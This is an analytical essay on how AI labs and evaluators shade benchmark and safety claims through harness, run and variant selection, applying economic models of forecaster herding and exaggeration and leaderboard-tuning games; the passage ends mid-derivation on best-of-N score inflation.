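# How competing AI labs and evaluators shade their capability and safety claims

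## What does it mean to shade a claim about an AI model?

Shading a claim about an AI model means reporting a result, or choosing how to produce and present it, so that readers infer something other than the lab or evaluator's own best estimate. A shaded score can accurately record a test run and still mislead readers. When a company releases a large AI model, it usually publishes test scores, often beside those of competing models. Customers, journalists, investors and officials use these scores to judge which model is ahead, what it can do and whether it is safe to deploy. In most cases the company ran the tests itself and has an interest in the results.

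### Benchmarks, leaderboards and who publishes the scores

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato et al.), a review of about 110 critical studies, adds to this definition that researchers have settled on the combination as a shared way to compare models and treat it as representing some ability. For example, GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice science questions, and SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software bugs that a model must fix so that the program passes its tests. People mostly care about the results as evidence of latent capability, meaning how good a model is at science or programming apart from any preparation for the test.

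A leaderboard ranks models by score. *The Trust Paradox* (2026), a study of how computer scientists use leaderboards, distinguishes static leaderboards, which rank models on fixed test sets, from arena-based ones, which rank them on human votes. On Arena, the best-known arena-based site, visitors compare two models' answers to the same question and vote for the better one. The site combines these votes into a rating for each model, similar to a chess rating.

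A language model cannot sit most of these tests unaided. It needs a harness: the software, prompts, tools and limits through which somebody runs it on the test. (Many engineers say "scaffold" for the part that operates the model and hands it tools.)

Developers usually report safety results in a system card, a document published at a model's release that covers its tests, risks and safeguards. Some results concern a safety threshold, a level of dangerous capability (such as real help to someone building a biological weapon) at which the developer has said stronger safeguards or other duties apply. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, point out that the leading developers have tied their deployment decisions to such thresholds. A lab would ordinarily like a high capability score, but may find a low one more convenient near a threshold.

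Most published numbers are first-party results, meaning the developer both measured and published them. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026), a statistical comparison of 34 models, reports that scores for the most advanced models are mostly self-reported and that independent verification follows weeks to months later. Third-party results come from leaderboard operators such as Arena and Artificial Analysis, independent evaluators such as Epoch AI and METR, industry bodies, and government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

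The line between developers and evaluators is not always clear. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself, with documented settings, and fills out its public database with results from official leaderboards and primary sources, so a reader may find a developer's own figure on an evaluator's page. OpenAI also funded FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) recounts that the two organisations kept quiet about the funding until OpenAI announced a model that scored well on the benchmark.

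Outsiders have a harder time checking safety results, partly for a good reason. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. It recommends publishing totals but restricting access to the detailed evidence, because releasing the exact prompts would help attackers and make it harder to show that nobody had trained a model on them.

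### From model to headline

Suppose a lab wants to put one SWE-bench Verified score in its launch announcement. The engineers who know the model best would guess that the version going to customers fixes about 75% of bugs like those in the benchmark. Before the lab publishes the score, several people will make choices that could change it.

They start with the variant. A lab close to release has many versions of a model in hand, and it may test the strongest, provided readers know that customers will get a different one. (Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, has said that the Llama 4 team used different models for different benchmarks, a case that Branford and Kraft discuss.)

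The harness can matter more than any of the factors discussed below. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching harnesses moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points, and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15. No harness is neutral. A standard one makes models comparable, while a tailored one comes closer to showing what a model can do inside a finished product but also lets a lab keep adjusting it until the test score goes up. The programming interface that carries the requests also affects scores. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on the tau-bench test between its own interface and the common standard.

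Next, the lab chooses which runs to report. Models answer with some randomness, so the same model gets a different score each time. Epoch AI varied the prompt and the randomness setting for one open model on GPQA Diamond and got averages from 74% to 80%. It saw about as much variation when it changed nothing. The lab can publish its first run, the average of ten, or the best. It can also allow several attempts at each task and count the task as solved if any attempt succeeds, a measure called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. At k = 4, a bug that the model fixes half the time counts as fixed 94% of the time. Pass@k is a real measurement, but a reader who compares it with a rival's single-attempt score will be badly misled.

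Some tasks may not run. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure trouble. A model that solves 358 of 477 scores 75.1%. Over the full 500, its score could be between 71.6% and 76.2%, depending on how many of the missing 23 it would solve.

Developers then choose which results to show. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) took its list of important tests from the headline tables of five recent release reports, on the assumption that a benchmark must be important if several developers chose it independently. The method depends on developers being selective, and a reader of one such table cannot see what the lab left out. Labs also choose which of their rivals' scores to show. *Understanding AI Benchmarks*, a post on a personal blog, mentions stale baselines, which are competitors'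 old scores on a test that has since changed. It also mentions labs deleting test cases they consider unfair.

Labs and evaluators can shade a claim further through their choice of chart axis. Bars for 77% and 75% look almost alike on an axis that starts at zero, but if the axis starts at 70%, the first bar is 40% taller than the second.

Finally, a claim can be shaded in the sentence that most people will read. In October 2026 Google announced that its Gemini 4 Carbon model ranked first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, with a score of 59. PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* put the rank in its headline and the score further down. The article also repeated a statement by Google's Chrome team that Carbon did more than ten times better than an unnamed competitor's model at writing good security fixes. Both claims may well be right, but a rank doesn't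 show how large the lead is, and nobody can check a comparison with an unnamed model.

### What counts as shading

Somebody has to make each of these choices, and none of them is shading in itself. Shading is a gap that the reporter has chosen to create between *m*, the reporter's best estimate of what readers want to know, given everything the reporter knows, and *r*, the estimate an ordinary reader will form from the publication. For the imaginary lab, *m* is 75%. If it publishes "80%, best of five runs, average 75%", a careful reader ends up close to 75% and the lab has shaded little or nothing. If it publishes "80%" alone, most readers will take that for the typical result, so the lab has shaded the claim even though the figure is correct.

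In an honest error, *r* and *m* agree, and both are wrong. IQuest-Coder, a fairly small coding model, beat much larger competitors on SWE-bench. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, a developer then discovered that the test environment was apparently misconfigured, so that it contained each project's later history, including the fixes, and the model had read the solutions there. On that account, the high score was a mistake, but a lab that learned of such a leak and kept quoting the score would be shading its claim.

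Shading uses real measurements, so it is harder to detect and much easier to defend than fabrication, which means publishing a number that no run produced.

Making the model better at the test changes the model, not the report. Often this is real progress, since a model that programs better will fix more bugs. It can also be benchmark-specific tuning, which means training or adjusting a model to score better on one test without a matching general improvement. Branford and Kraft relay the suspicion that developers choose training examples that closely resemble the SWE-bench tasks. A tuned model's score on that test is still accurate, but a lab shades its claim when it presents the score as evidence of a general skill that the lab does not believe the model has.

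Shading has four directions:

| Direction | Example |
|---|---|
| Up | A lab presents the best of five runs as a typical one. |
| Down | A lab that believes its model is close to a safety threshold tests it with few attempts and reports a comfortable margin. |
| Toward rivals (herding) | A lab believes its model scores about 70% where rivals claim 80%, and adjusts the harness until it can publish 79%. |
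| Away from rivals (exaggeration) | A lab that thinks its model about equal to the others publishes only the tests on which it is far ahead. |

Shading moves a claim up or down, and it can also move the claim toward or away from other people's claims. For example, a lab whose best estimate is 83% when its rivals are at 80% might publish 81% because a larger lead might look suspicious. It has then shaded both down and toward its rivals. Economists have modeled when forecasters herd and when they exaggerate, and much of that reasoning applies to labs. Evaluators can shade too, since they also have a best estimate and a reason to care how people receive it.

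### Sampling error

An outsider who suspects shading cannot see *m*. They have only the published score and perhaps, some weeks later, someone else's measurement of the same model. Those two will differ by chance even without shading.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the arithmetic. Treat the tasks in a benchmark as a random draw from all the tasks of that kind that its makers might have used. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* independent tasks right, the standard error of its score, which is the typical size of the chance deviation, is

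$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 75% on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 1.9 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 71% to 79%. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the same score has a standard error of about 3.1 points.

A lead is the difference between two noisy scores. If both models score around 75% on 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 2.7 points, so the lead must exceed roughly 5.4 points to pass the usual test of significance. An analyst who has both models' results on each task, which a table of percentages doesn't provide, can detect a smaller lead because models tend to fail on the same hard tasks and some of the noise cancels. If the two sets of results have a correlation of 0.5, the threshold falls to about 3.8 points. The tasks may also be less independent than the formula assumes. On DROP,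 a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, Miller found that the proper standard error was three times the one calculated by assuming independence.

Many launch-day leads are smaller than this. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for such comparisons, notes that a 2-point gap is often within the noise even on a benchmark of a few thousand items. Yet Miller describes an industry custom of printing the highest number in bold without necessarily testing whether the lead is significant. Academic authors are not obviously more careful. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) examined 227 research papers that used an AI judge to compare systems, and concluded that the field reports differences much smaller than its evaluations can detect.

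Noise therefore explains some of the gaps that look like dishonesty, but it can also hide small amounts of real dishonesty. Epoch AI compared the published GPQA Diamond scores of models from eight developers with its own runs. (Seven developers had reported their own scores, and the eighth, Mistral, had endorsed a third party's.) None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic over-estimation is rare. This is good evidence that labs don't routinely inflate their scores by large amounts, at least on a simple test that anyone can rerun. But Epoch's standard errors were 2 to 3 points, too large to detect a lab inflating its score by one point. Six of the seven self-reported scores were above Epoch's, and the average difference across the seven was 1.1 points. That could easily be due to chance, but it could also easily come from a mild habit of publishing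 the better run.

### What rank buys

An organisation can benefit from a lead that is too small to be statistically significant, because many readers look only at the ranking. The rank reward is what an organisation gains from its place in a ranking, rather than from its score.

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) matched Arena ratings with traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Models within 150 points of the Arena leader accounted for 70% of the observed use. This association doesn't show that high ratings bring in customers, because good models would attract both votes and customers without a leaderboard. The 150-point range is also wide, because under the usual rating formula a model 150 points behind the leader would still win about three in ten votes against it. The finding is consistent with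 a reward for ranking near the top, but it doesn't measure how much first place adds.

Competing models have also moved closer together. Raman and colleagues found that between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, and the gap to the fiftieth by 66%. Shading a score by the same few points therefore moves a model past more of its rivals. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported in July 2026 that first place on Epoch's composite index of model capability had changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. An independent check that takes weeks or months may well arrive after the lead has changed hands again.

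The evidence on investors and recruits is thinner. Dave and colleagues write that capital flows toward high scorers, but they assume this for a simulation rather than measuring it. Branford and Kraft list recognition, downloads, citations and institutional trust among the winners' rewards, and recognition presumably helps with hiring. The amount labs will spend on a score is an indirect sign of its value. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to do well on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI.

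A high benchmark score can help or hurt an AI developer with regulators. Eriksson and colleagues explain that the EU AI Act gives benchmarks a role in showing that high-risk systems are accurate and robust, so a good result helps the developer. The Act also gives them a role in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risk, a classification that brings further duties. A lab may therefore want its model to look stronger in the launch table than in the system card.

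## When does rivalry push a report toward rivals' claims, and when away from them?

Rivalry pushes a report toward rivals' claims when the reporter mainly wants to look well informed, and away from them when most of the reward goes to whoever comes first. Economists developed this theory to explain how professional forecasters predict growth or company earnings. AI labs only partly resemble these forecasters, so the theory is easier to judge in its original setting.

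### Why wanting to look well informed leads to herding

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, imagine a forecaster who has to predict a number, *x*, that everyone will eventually learn, such as next year's economic growth. She starts with the same rough expectation as everybody else, which has a mean µ and a precision ν. (Precision is one divided by the variance, so higher precision means less uncertainty.) She also knows some things that other people don't. The model boils these down to a private signal *s*, which equals *x* plus a random error and has precision τ. Her honest forecast is the average of µ and *s*, weighted by their precisions:

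$$E[x \mid s] = \frac{\nu\mu + \tau s}{\nu + \tau}$$

Suppose the consensus is 60, her signal is 80, and each has a standard deviation of ten points. They are equally precise, so her honest forecast is 70. (If we count in units of ten points, this is the case τ = ν = 1.)

Now suppose she cares only about her reputation for having good information. Once people learn *x*, they infer her signal from her forecast, and the closer that signal was to *x*, the more talented they think she is. If they assume she is honest and she reports 70, they will infer that her signal was 80. But she expects *x* to be around 70, so she would look better if they thought her signal had been 70. An honest forecaster with a signal of 70 would report 65, so she reports 65. In general, she puts a weight of (τ/(τ+ν))² on her signal where an honest forecaster would put τ/(τ+ν), which here means a quarter rather than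 a half.

Her wish to look accurate makes her less accurate because people are judging the information behind her forecast rather than the forecast itself. If they had committed in advance to score her on the distance between her forecast and *x*, she would do best to report 70. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, explain that experts worry an extreme prediction will look like the product of noise.

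This trick works only on naive readers. Readers who expect her to shade will correct for it, so she has a reason to shade further, and the process never settles at a point where readers can work out her exact signal. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that she can still credibly communicate something coarser, such as whether her signal was above or below the consensus. In our example, rational readers would translate "above" into a forecast of about 65.6 and "below" into about 54.4. Neither figure is biased, since 65.6 is the average honest forecast of everyone whose signal was above 60. But forecasters with signals of 62 and 95 send the same message, so readers lose much of what the forecasters know.

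The argument also assumes that she doesn't know how talented she is. Talented forecasters have good reason to trust their own signals, so their honest forecasts tend to be further from the consensus. Someone who knows her own ability can therefore try to look talented by moving away from the consensus. In the examples in *Reputational cheap talk*, if readers take the report as an honest best estimate, experts exaggerate when they know their own ability.

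### Why a contest leads to exaggeration

Ottaviani and Sørensen then change the reward to a prize for whichever of many forecasters comes closest to *x*. With enough competitors, a forecaster wins only if she is exactly right, and she shares the prize with everyone else who is.

Suppose all her rivals are honest. Reporting 70 gives her the best chance of being right, and that chance falls slowly near its peak. Moving to 71 lowers it by about 1% but reduces the number of rivals she would share the prize with by about 10%. All of them give some weight to the consensus of 60, so the further *x* turns out to be from 60, the fewer of them will have predicted it. In this example, her best reply to honest rivals is to report 80 and ignore the consensus completely.

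Her rivals can work this out too. As they exaggerate, their reports spread out and fewer land near the consensus, so she has less reason to avoid it. The process settles when everyone puts a weight of about 0.618 on their own signal, and she reports 72.4.

A contest distorts forecasts, but a reader who knows the rule behind the distortion can still recover the information in them. From a contest forecast of 72.4, the reader can work back to a signal of 80 and then to an honest forecast of 70.

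### Combining the two incentives

Most forecasters presumably want to look well informed and also to win. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, combine these motives in one payoff:

$$U = u_r^{\delta}\, u_c^{1-\delta}, \qquad \theta = \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

Here *u*ᵣ is the payoff from reputation, *u*꜀ is the payoff from the contest, and θ is the weight on reputation relative to the contest. At θ = 0 there is only the contest. (One passage of their chapter labels the pure cases the other way round, but the formulas follow this definition.) The forecaster reports

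$$f = (1-\alpha)\mu + \alpha s$$

where the weight on her own signal is

$$\alpha(\theta) = \frac{\sqrt{\tau(4\nu+\tau) - \dfrac{8\theta\nu^2}{\tau+\nu}} - \tau}{2\nu}$$

The more she cares about her reputation, the smaller α gets. She is honest only if α happens to equal τ/(τ+ν), which requires

$$\theta = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\tau\nu}{\tau+\nu}$$

Below this balance point she exaggerates, and above it she herds. For the forecaster with a consensus of 60, a signal of 80 and τ = ν = 1, the balance point is 0.25:

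| Weight on reputation, θ | Weight on own signal, α | Report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure contest) | 0.618 | 72.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.500 | 70.0 (honest) |
| 0.50 | 0.366 | 67.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.207 | 64.1 |
| approaching 1 | approaching 0 | approaching 60 |

The formula stops applying at θ = 1. Beyond that point, she cares so much about her reputation that readers can no longer recover her signal, and she can send at most a coarse message, such as "above" or "below."

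So two distorted incentives can produce an honest report if they cancel out, but that would take some luck because the balance point depends on how good everyone's information is. The model also suggests that ranking people on relative performance alone can be useful. An informed reader can correct for the exaggeration that rankings cause, but nobody can recover what a forecaster has left out to protect her reputation.

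Readers who correct for exaggeration will misread an honest forecaster, though. Suppose they expect everyone to behave as in a pure contest, and one forecaster honestly reports 70. They will infer that her signal was about 76 and that her true estimate is 68. Because they mark down her honest report, she has a reason to exaggerate like everyone else.

### Imitation in sequence

In these models everyone reports at the same time, whereas AI labs launch one after another and can read their rivals' announcements first. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, studied a closer case, in which managers may copy one another's investment decisions and ignore substantial information of their own. Copying is bad for society, but it can be sensible for a manager worried about her reputation in the job market.

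Their model has two managers, each either smart or dumb, and neither knows which they are. Smart managers get useful signals about whether an investment will pay off, while dumb ones get noise. The first manager decides whether to invest, and the second sees that decision before making their own. The job market later judges both on their decisions and on how the investment turned out.

Scharfstein and Stein assumed that smart managers tend to see the same thing, even when it is misleading. If two managers disagree, at least one of them is probably dumb, but if they agree and turn out to be wrong, both may have been smart and unlucky. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *Reputational Herding*, describes this as sharing the blame, since the market thinks better of a manager who made the same decision as the others, whatever happens to the investment.

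The blame-sharing assumption is unnecessary. In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, a comment on the original paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) show that the second manager will usually imitate the first even if their signals are independent. Suppose that everybody initially gives an investment a 55% chance of success, and that an average manager's signal is right 60% of the time. The first manager gets a good signal and invests, which raises the estimated chance to about 65%. The second gets a bad signal, which cancels the good one and brings her estimate back to 55%. She still thinks the investment is more likely to succeed than to fail, so her best chance of looking smart is to invest.

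If success would earn $1 million and failure would lose $1.5 million, this costs her employer $125,000 on average. Anyone watching also learns nothing from her decision, because she would have invested whatever her signal was. Scharfstein and Stein missed this case because they assumed starting odds at which a contradictory signal leaves the second manager exactly indifferent. Blame-sharing tips her toward imitation at those odds and strengthens her tendency to imitate at others.

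In a more recent model, from *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, decision makers with a high reputation are less likely to herd because they have more confidence in their own information and their reputation protects them if things go badly. Herding is more likely among experts whose information is highly correlated.

### What financial analysts do

We can test for herding by checking whether a forecaster's error can be predicted from her forecast. An honest forecaster has already used everything she knows, so her error should be unpredictable. The truth will tend to lie further from the consensus than her forecast does if she herds, and closer to the consensus if she exaggerates her disagreement with it.

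Most studies of company earnings forecasts find exaggeration. Marinovic and colleagues review two, by Chen and Jiang and by Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati. The two studies used different methods, and both found that analysts put too much weight on their own information. By contrast, Jegadeesh and Kim found that stock prices react more strongly to an analyst's recommendation when it is further from the consensus, which is consistent with analysts herding and departing from the consensus only when they have a good reason. This seems to me like weaker evidence, because it shows how investors judge bold recommendations rather than what the analysts privately believed.

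Several studies found that inexperienced analysts herd more, as you would expect if they still have a reputation to earn. Lamont found that older forecasters make more extreme and less accurate predictions. Their reputations may be less at risk, or they may be surer of their ability.

Marinovic and colleagues also fitted their model to 1,318 forecasts of American economic growth that *Business Week* collected from 1972 to 2004. The forecasters put a weight of about 0.27 on their own information, twice the honest weight of 0.13. The formula for a pure contest, with the same precisions, gives 0.32, so their weight was roughly 70% of the way from the honest weight to the pure contest weight.

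I wouldn't rely heavily on this estimate. There were 1,318 forecasts but only 33 years of outcomes, and the same events surprise everyone forecasting a given year. Keane and Runkle raised this problem about earlier studies and argued that it makes the evidence of bias much less significant than it looks. Overconfidence would produce the same pattern, because a forecaster who overrates her own information will put too much weight on it even if she is trying to be honest.

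Marinovic and colleagues found that forecasts in the anonymous Survey of Professional Forecasters were more spread out than the signed ones in *Business Week*. This is some evidence against the idea that publicity causes exaggeration, since nobody can build a reputation or win a prize with an unsigned forecast. However, the comparison may not tell us much, because many forecasters apparently send the anonymous survey the number they have already prepared for the public.

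Overall, the evidence favors exaggeration among earnings and growth forecasters, although it can't tell us how much of this is strategic.

### How AI labs differ from forecasters

These models fit independent evaluators such as METR or Epoch AI fairly well, because evaluators measure other organizations' products and depend on a reputation for accuracy. The models fit labs less well.

Labs differ from forecasters mainly in that they describe their own products. A forecaster who correctly predicts a recession looks good, but a lab that correctly reports a poor score shows that its model is poor as well as that it measures honestly. A lab therefore gains from high claims as well as from accurate ones. It can also change what it reports on, for example by training its model for a particular benchmark, whereas the forecasters in these economic models can't affect growth.

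Labs also differ from forecasters in that they compete for the highest score on a leaderboard, while forecasters in a contest compete to be the most accurate. Forecasters therefore exaggerate in both directions. For example, a forecaster with a signal of 40 would report about 47.6 if the consensus were 60. Labs overclaim when they exaggerate, because no lab has a reason to exaggerate how bad its model is at programming.

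In the forecasting models, everyone eventually learns *x*, and a forecaster who is wrong wins nothing. But some of the labs' claims never get checked, and by the time an outsider checks one, the lab may already have collected much of the reward for first place.

Finally, unlike forecasters, who all predict the same number, each lab measures a different model. A rival's score of 80% is a "consensus" only in that it shapes what readers expect from the next leading model. Treating rivals' scores as a consensus is more reasonable now than it was two years ago, because the top models have moved closer together, but a lab could still have an excellent reason to report a score 15 points away from everyone else's.

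Marinovic and colleagues address part of the problem by extending their model to biased forecasters. Wall Street analysts are often biased toward optimism, because it can bring investment-banking business to their employers and help them get information from the companies they cover. Hong and Kubik found that more optimistic analysts had more successful careers, even after accounting for accuracy. The extension adds a term β to the reputational payoff, so that the market thinks best of a forecaster whose signal looks β points higher than the outcome. Forecasts are then too high on average, and the bias grows with β.

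Suppose β is ten points for the earlier forecaster with naive readers and a consensus of 60. If her signal is 80, she expects *x* to be 70 and wants readers to think her signal was 80, so she honestly reports 70. If her signal is 40, she expects *x* to be 50 and wants readers to think her signal was 60, so she reports 60. The reward for optimism cancels the pull toward the consensus when the news is good and doubles it when the news is bad. A lab in her position would report a strong result accurately and present a weak one as average.

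The extension also implies that more competition should reduce this bias, and some evidence from analysts supports this. Hong and Kacperczyk studied mergers between brokerage houses, which left fewer analysts competing, and found that bias tends to be lower with more competition. I doubt this carries over to labs. In the model, the reward for optimism comes through reputation, and a stronger contest weakens that reward. A lab's reward for a high claim comes largely from the contest itself, because the high claim wins first place.

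### Which predictions survive

All of this research concerns forecasters and managers, so applying it to AI labs is an inference. The exact weights don't carry over, because nobody knows what θ or β would be for a lab. The result that informed readers can undo the distortion doesn't carry over either, because they would need to know how much each lab shades its claims. Three predictions seem robust enough to test.

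We should expect labs to match their rivals' claims where checking is weak. Marinovic and colleagues point out that if nobody ever observed the outcome, forecasters who cared only about reputation would always repeat the consensus. If high claims are also rewarded, a lab that privately rates its model below its rivals' claims has a strong reason to raise its own. A lab that rates its model above them has much less reason to come down, unless it worries that nobody will believe its number. We should therefore expect claims to bunch together because weaker labs have raised theirs, and those labs' scores to fall the most when an outsider reruns the test. Bunching alone would be weak evidence of this, because labs with similar methods and data are likely to build similar models. Labs that know their own ability well may also have a reason to stand out, which would weaken the herding.

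The theory also predicts overclaiming where only first place is rewarded. This should be strongest among labs close to the top, since a lab in eighth place can't reach first by inflating its score by a few points. It should be weaker where customers run their own tests or care more about the score than the rank. If readers come to expect overclaiming and discount everyone's numbers, a lab that reports honestly will look worse than it is, just as the honest forecaster did when readers took her 70 for a 68. Overclaiming could therefore spread even to labs that would rather not do it.

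The last prediction is that labs will avoid being the outlier on bad safety news. Readers may conclude that a lab is careless if it alone reports that its model helps people make weapons, but they are more likely to blame the technology if five labs report this in the same month. As in the earlier blame-sharing argument, this gives a lab with a worrying result a reason to soften its wording or wait for another lab to report first. *Investment Busts, Reputation, and the Temptation to Blend in with the Crowd* (Grenadier, Malenko and Strebulaev, 2013) models a similar effect with failing projects. Managers delay abandoning them to protect their reputations, until a public shock forces a few projects to close regardless of their managers' quality. Many other managers then close their projects at the same time, including some projects that the shock didn't affect, because closing one no longer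 makes a manager stand out.

A lab that discloses a serious problem in its own model may benefit, because readers may conclude that it tests more carefully than its rivals. For that reason, a lab with a strong reputation for safety can probably risk disclosing first. If the others are waiting until their own bad results would stand out less, those results should appear in clusters, soon after a respected lab has published one or after an incident that affects the whole industry.

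## Why do leaderboards reward targeted preparation and selected entries?

Leaderboards reward targeted preparation because a lab just behind a rival can often pass it with a small, easy improvement on that one test. They also reward selected entries because a lab that tests many versions of a model and enters the top scorer will usually get a score that overstates how good that version is.

### Overtaking the model just ahead

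Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, describe targeted preparation as a game. Each developer has a model with a fixed latent capability, θ. The developer can raise the model's score on a benchmark with effort *e*, meaning benchmark-specific tuning, which Chen and colleagues measure in training steps. The score *v*(θ, *e*) rises with both capability and effort, but each extra step helps less than the one before, and the score eventually levels off. Effort costs *c*(*e*), and extra effort never gets cheaper. A model in place *r* earns a rank reward *R*ᵣ, such as customers or publicity, so its developer's payoff is

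$$U = R_r - c(e)$$

The developers know one another's capabilities, but the leaderboard's operator doesn't. All of them choose their effort at the same time.

Suppose Lab A would score 80 without tuning and Lab B would score 79. First place is worth $10 million more than second, and each extra point costs either lab $1 million. If neither lab tunes, B can spend $1.1 million, score 80.1 and take first place. A would then want to spend $0.2 million to retake the lead, B would want to respond, and so on, because a tenth of a point costs far less than first place is worth. At a score of 89, B would be spending the full $10 million that first place is worth, so it does better to give up and spend nothing. But then A is wasting its money, since its untuned model would beat B's. If A stops spending too, B can overtake it again for $1.1 million.

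So there is no pair of budgets that both labs would stick to after seeing the other's. In game theory's terms, the game has no Nash equilibrium, at least if each lab has to settle on a definite budget. Chen and colleagues prove something more general. If ties go to the stronger model, the only possible equilibrium is one in which nobody tunes at all. The weakest lab gains nothing from effort that leaves it in last place, so it stops. The lab above it is then safe without any effort and stops too, and the same reasoning continues up the leaderboard. But nobody will stay at zero unless every neighboring pair satisfies

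$$c(e_r^{\text{req}}) \ge R_{r-1} - R_r$$

where $e_r^{\text{req}}$ is the least effort that would take the model in place *r* past the one above it. One pair that fails this condition is enough to rule out an equilibrium. (The paper blames flat rewards at one point, but its theorem requires a large jump in reward between two neighboring places.)

Targeted preparation and selected entries start around the lowest rank that brings a reward, such as first place if only the winner benefits, or tenth if customers look at a top ten. Overtaking a rival also takes less effort when scores are close, which Chen and colleagues expect both on old benchmarks where every leading model does well and on very hard new ones where every model does badly.

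The theorem is somewhat narrower than the abstract's unqualified claim that current benchmarks create games without an equilibrium. The result holds only where the gain from overtaking a rival exceeds the effort required. The proof doesn't rule out equilibria in which labs vary their effort at random so that rivals can't predict it. The theorem also assumes that labs know each other's capabilities exactly, which real labs don't.

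Chen and colleagues also show that if an equilibrium does exist, it ranks the models correctly, because a stronger model needs less tuning to reach any given score. They therefore worry more that labs will keep tuning forever than that a leaderboard will settle on the wrong order.

### Giving every model the same preparation

A leaderboard's operator can make it harder for a lab to overtake a rival, though it can't control how much first place is worth to the lab. In tune-before-test, which Zhang and coauthors proposed in 2025, the evaluator gives every model the same task-specific training before testing it, so every model gets the easy gains. Chen and colleagues prove that more of this common training never reduces the effort needed to overtake a rival. When there is enough common training that overtaking isn't worth the effort at any rank, no lab has a reason to add its own tuning, and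 the ranking follows latent capability.

Their case study used five sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, and Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. They trained each model on the task for up to 3,000 steps of eight examples each, fitted a curve to its scores, and used the curves to find the fewest extra steps any model would need to overtake the one ranked above it. Without common tuning, 18 extra steps were enough to change the ranking, but after every model had been tuned for 3,000 steps, it would take at least 384,668 more.

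The shape of the curves explains most of this. In the fitted formula, the score depends on the logarithm of one plus the number of steps. The first 18 steps multiply that sum by 19, while a model that has already had 3,000 steps needs about 54,000 more to multiply it by 19. The figure in the case study is even higher, partly because the larger models also benefited more from the same tuning.

But Chen and colleagues got the figure of 384,668 steps by extending the curves to more than a hundred times the range of the data, so it shows little more than that the number is very large. They also had to use size as a proxy for latent capability and assume that Alibaba had prepared all five models about equally well for the test. Each model was at least twice as large as the next one down, whereas competing labs' best models may be much closer together and so easier to reorder. The curves for eight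 other benchmarks are some evidence that the general pattern isn't limited to Winogrande.

The leaderboard operator may need only a little tuning to remove the incentive for targeted preparation. In an example where moving up one place is worth 1,000 steps of effort, Chen and colleagues estimate that about four steps of common tuning would be enough. This is only a rough guide, because their formula omits a constant factor and the 1,000-step value is invented.

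Tune-before-test takes computing time, and an outside evaluator can't train a closed model without the developer's cooperation. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it also blurs the difference between what a model can do and how quickly it learns. Many new benchmarks don't come with training data, but this may be the easiest problem to fix. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a version that needs none. This version brought the rankings on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, much closer together, and it preserved the rankings on a pair of tests where they already agreed.

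### When a bigger prize helps

Capability is fixed in this game, so a bigger prize for first place can only increase tuning. Contestants who have time to do real research might respond differently. *On Benchmark Hacking in ML Contests* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) models a contest in which each contestant divides their effort between creative and mechanistic work. Creative effort makes a model better in general, and more able contestants get more out of it. Mechanistic effort, such as a brute-force search over training settings, only fits the model to the contest's test and works equally well for everyone.

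Qiu and colleagues define benchmark hacking as the extra mechanistic effort that contestants put in when competing rather than working alone. In equilibrium, only contestants below a certain ability hack. More top-heavy rewards lead to more creative work, because such work takes a lot of effort that a large prize can justify.

Their evidence comes from nearly 1,500 programs submitted to competitions on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, before ChatGPT appeared. A language model counted the creative and mechanistic techniques in each program, and humans checked some of its judgments. More able contestants used more creative techniques than less able ones, but about the same number of mechanistic ones. (The September version of the paper, retitled *Performance Manipulation*, reports about 50% more creative techniques in one passage and about twice as many in another.) This fits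 the paper's model, but everyone in the sample was competing, so the comparison can't show how much of the mechanistic work the competition caused. The contestants were also individuals, and a company with thousands of employees and a share price may behave differently.

The disagreement about top-heavy rewards is over whether contestants can still improve their models. A few weeks before a launch, a lab's model is mostly finished, so a large prize for first place mainly encourages tuning. Over several years, the same prize also encourages research. Qiu and colleagues' result is therefore a reason not to blame competition for everything, but it gives little reason to trust the score in a launch announcement.

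### How picking the best variant inflates a score

A lab can also climb a leaderboard without tuning anything. Suppose it has *N* variants of a model, all equally good. It tests each of them and enters the one with the highest score. If the measurement errors are independent and normally distributed with standard error σ, the winning score will on average be too high by

$$E[\max(\hat\beta_1, \ldots, \hat\beta_N)] - \beta = m_N\,\sigma$$

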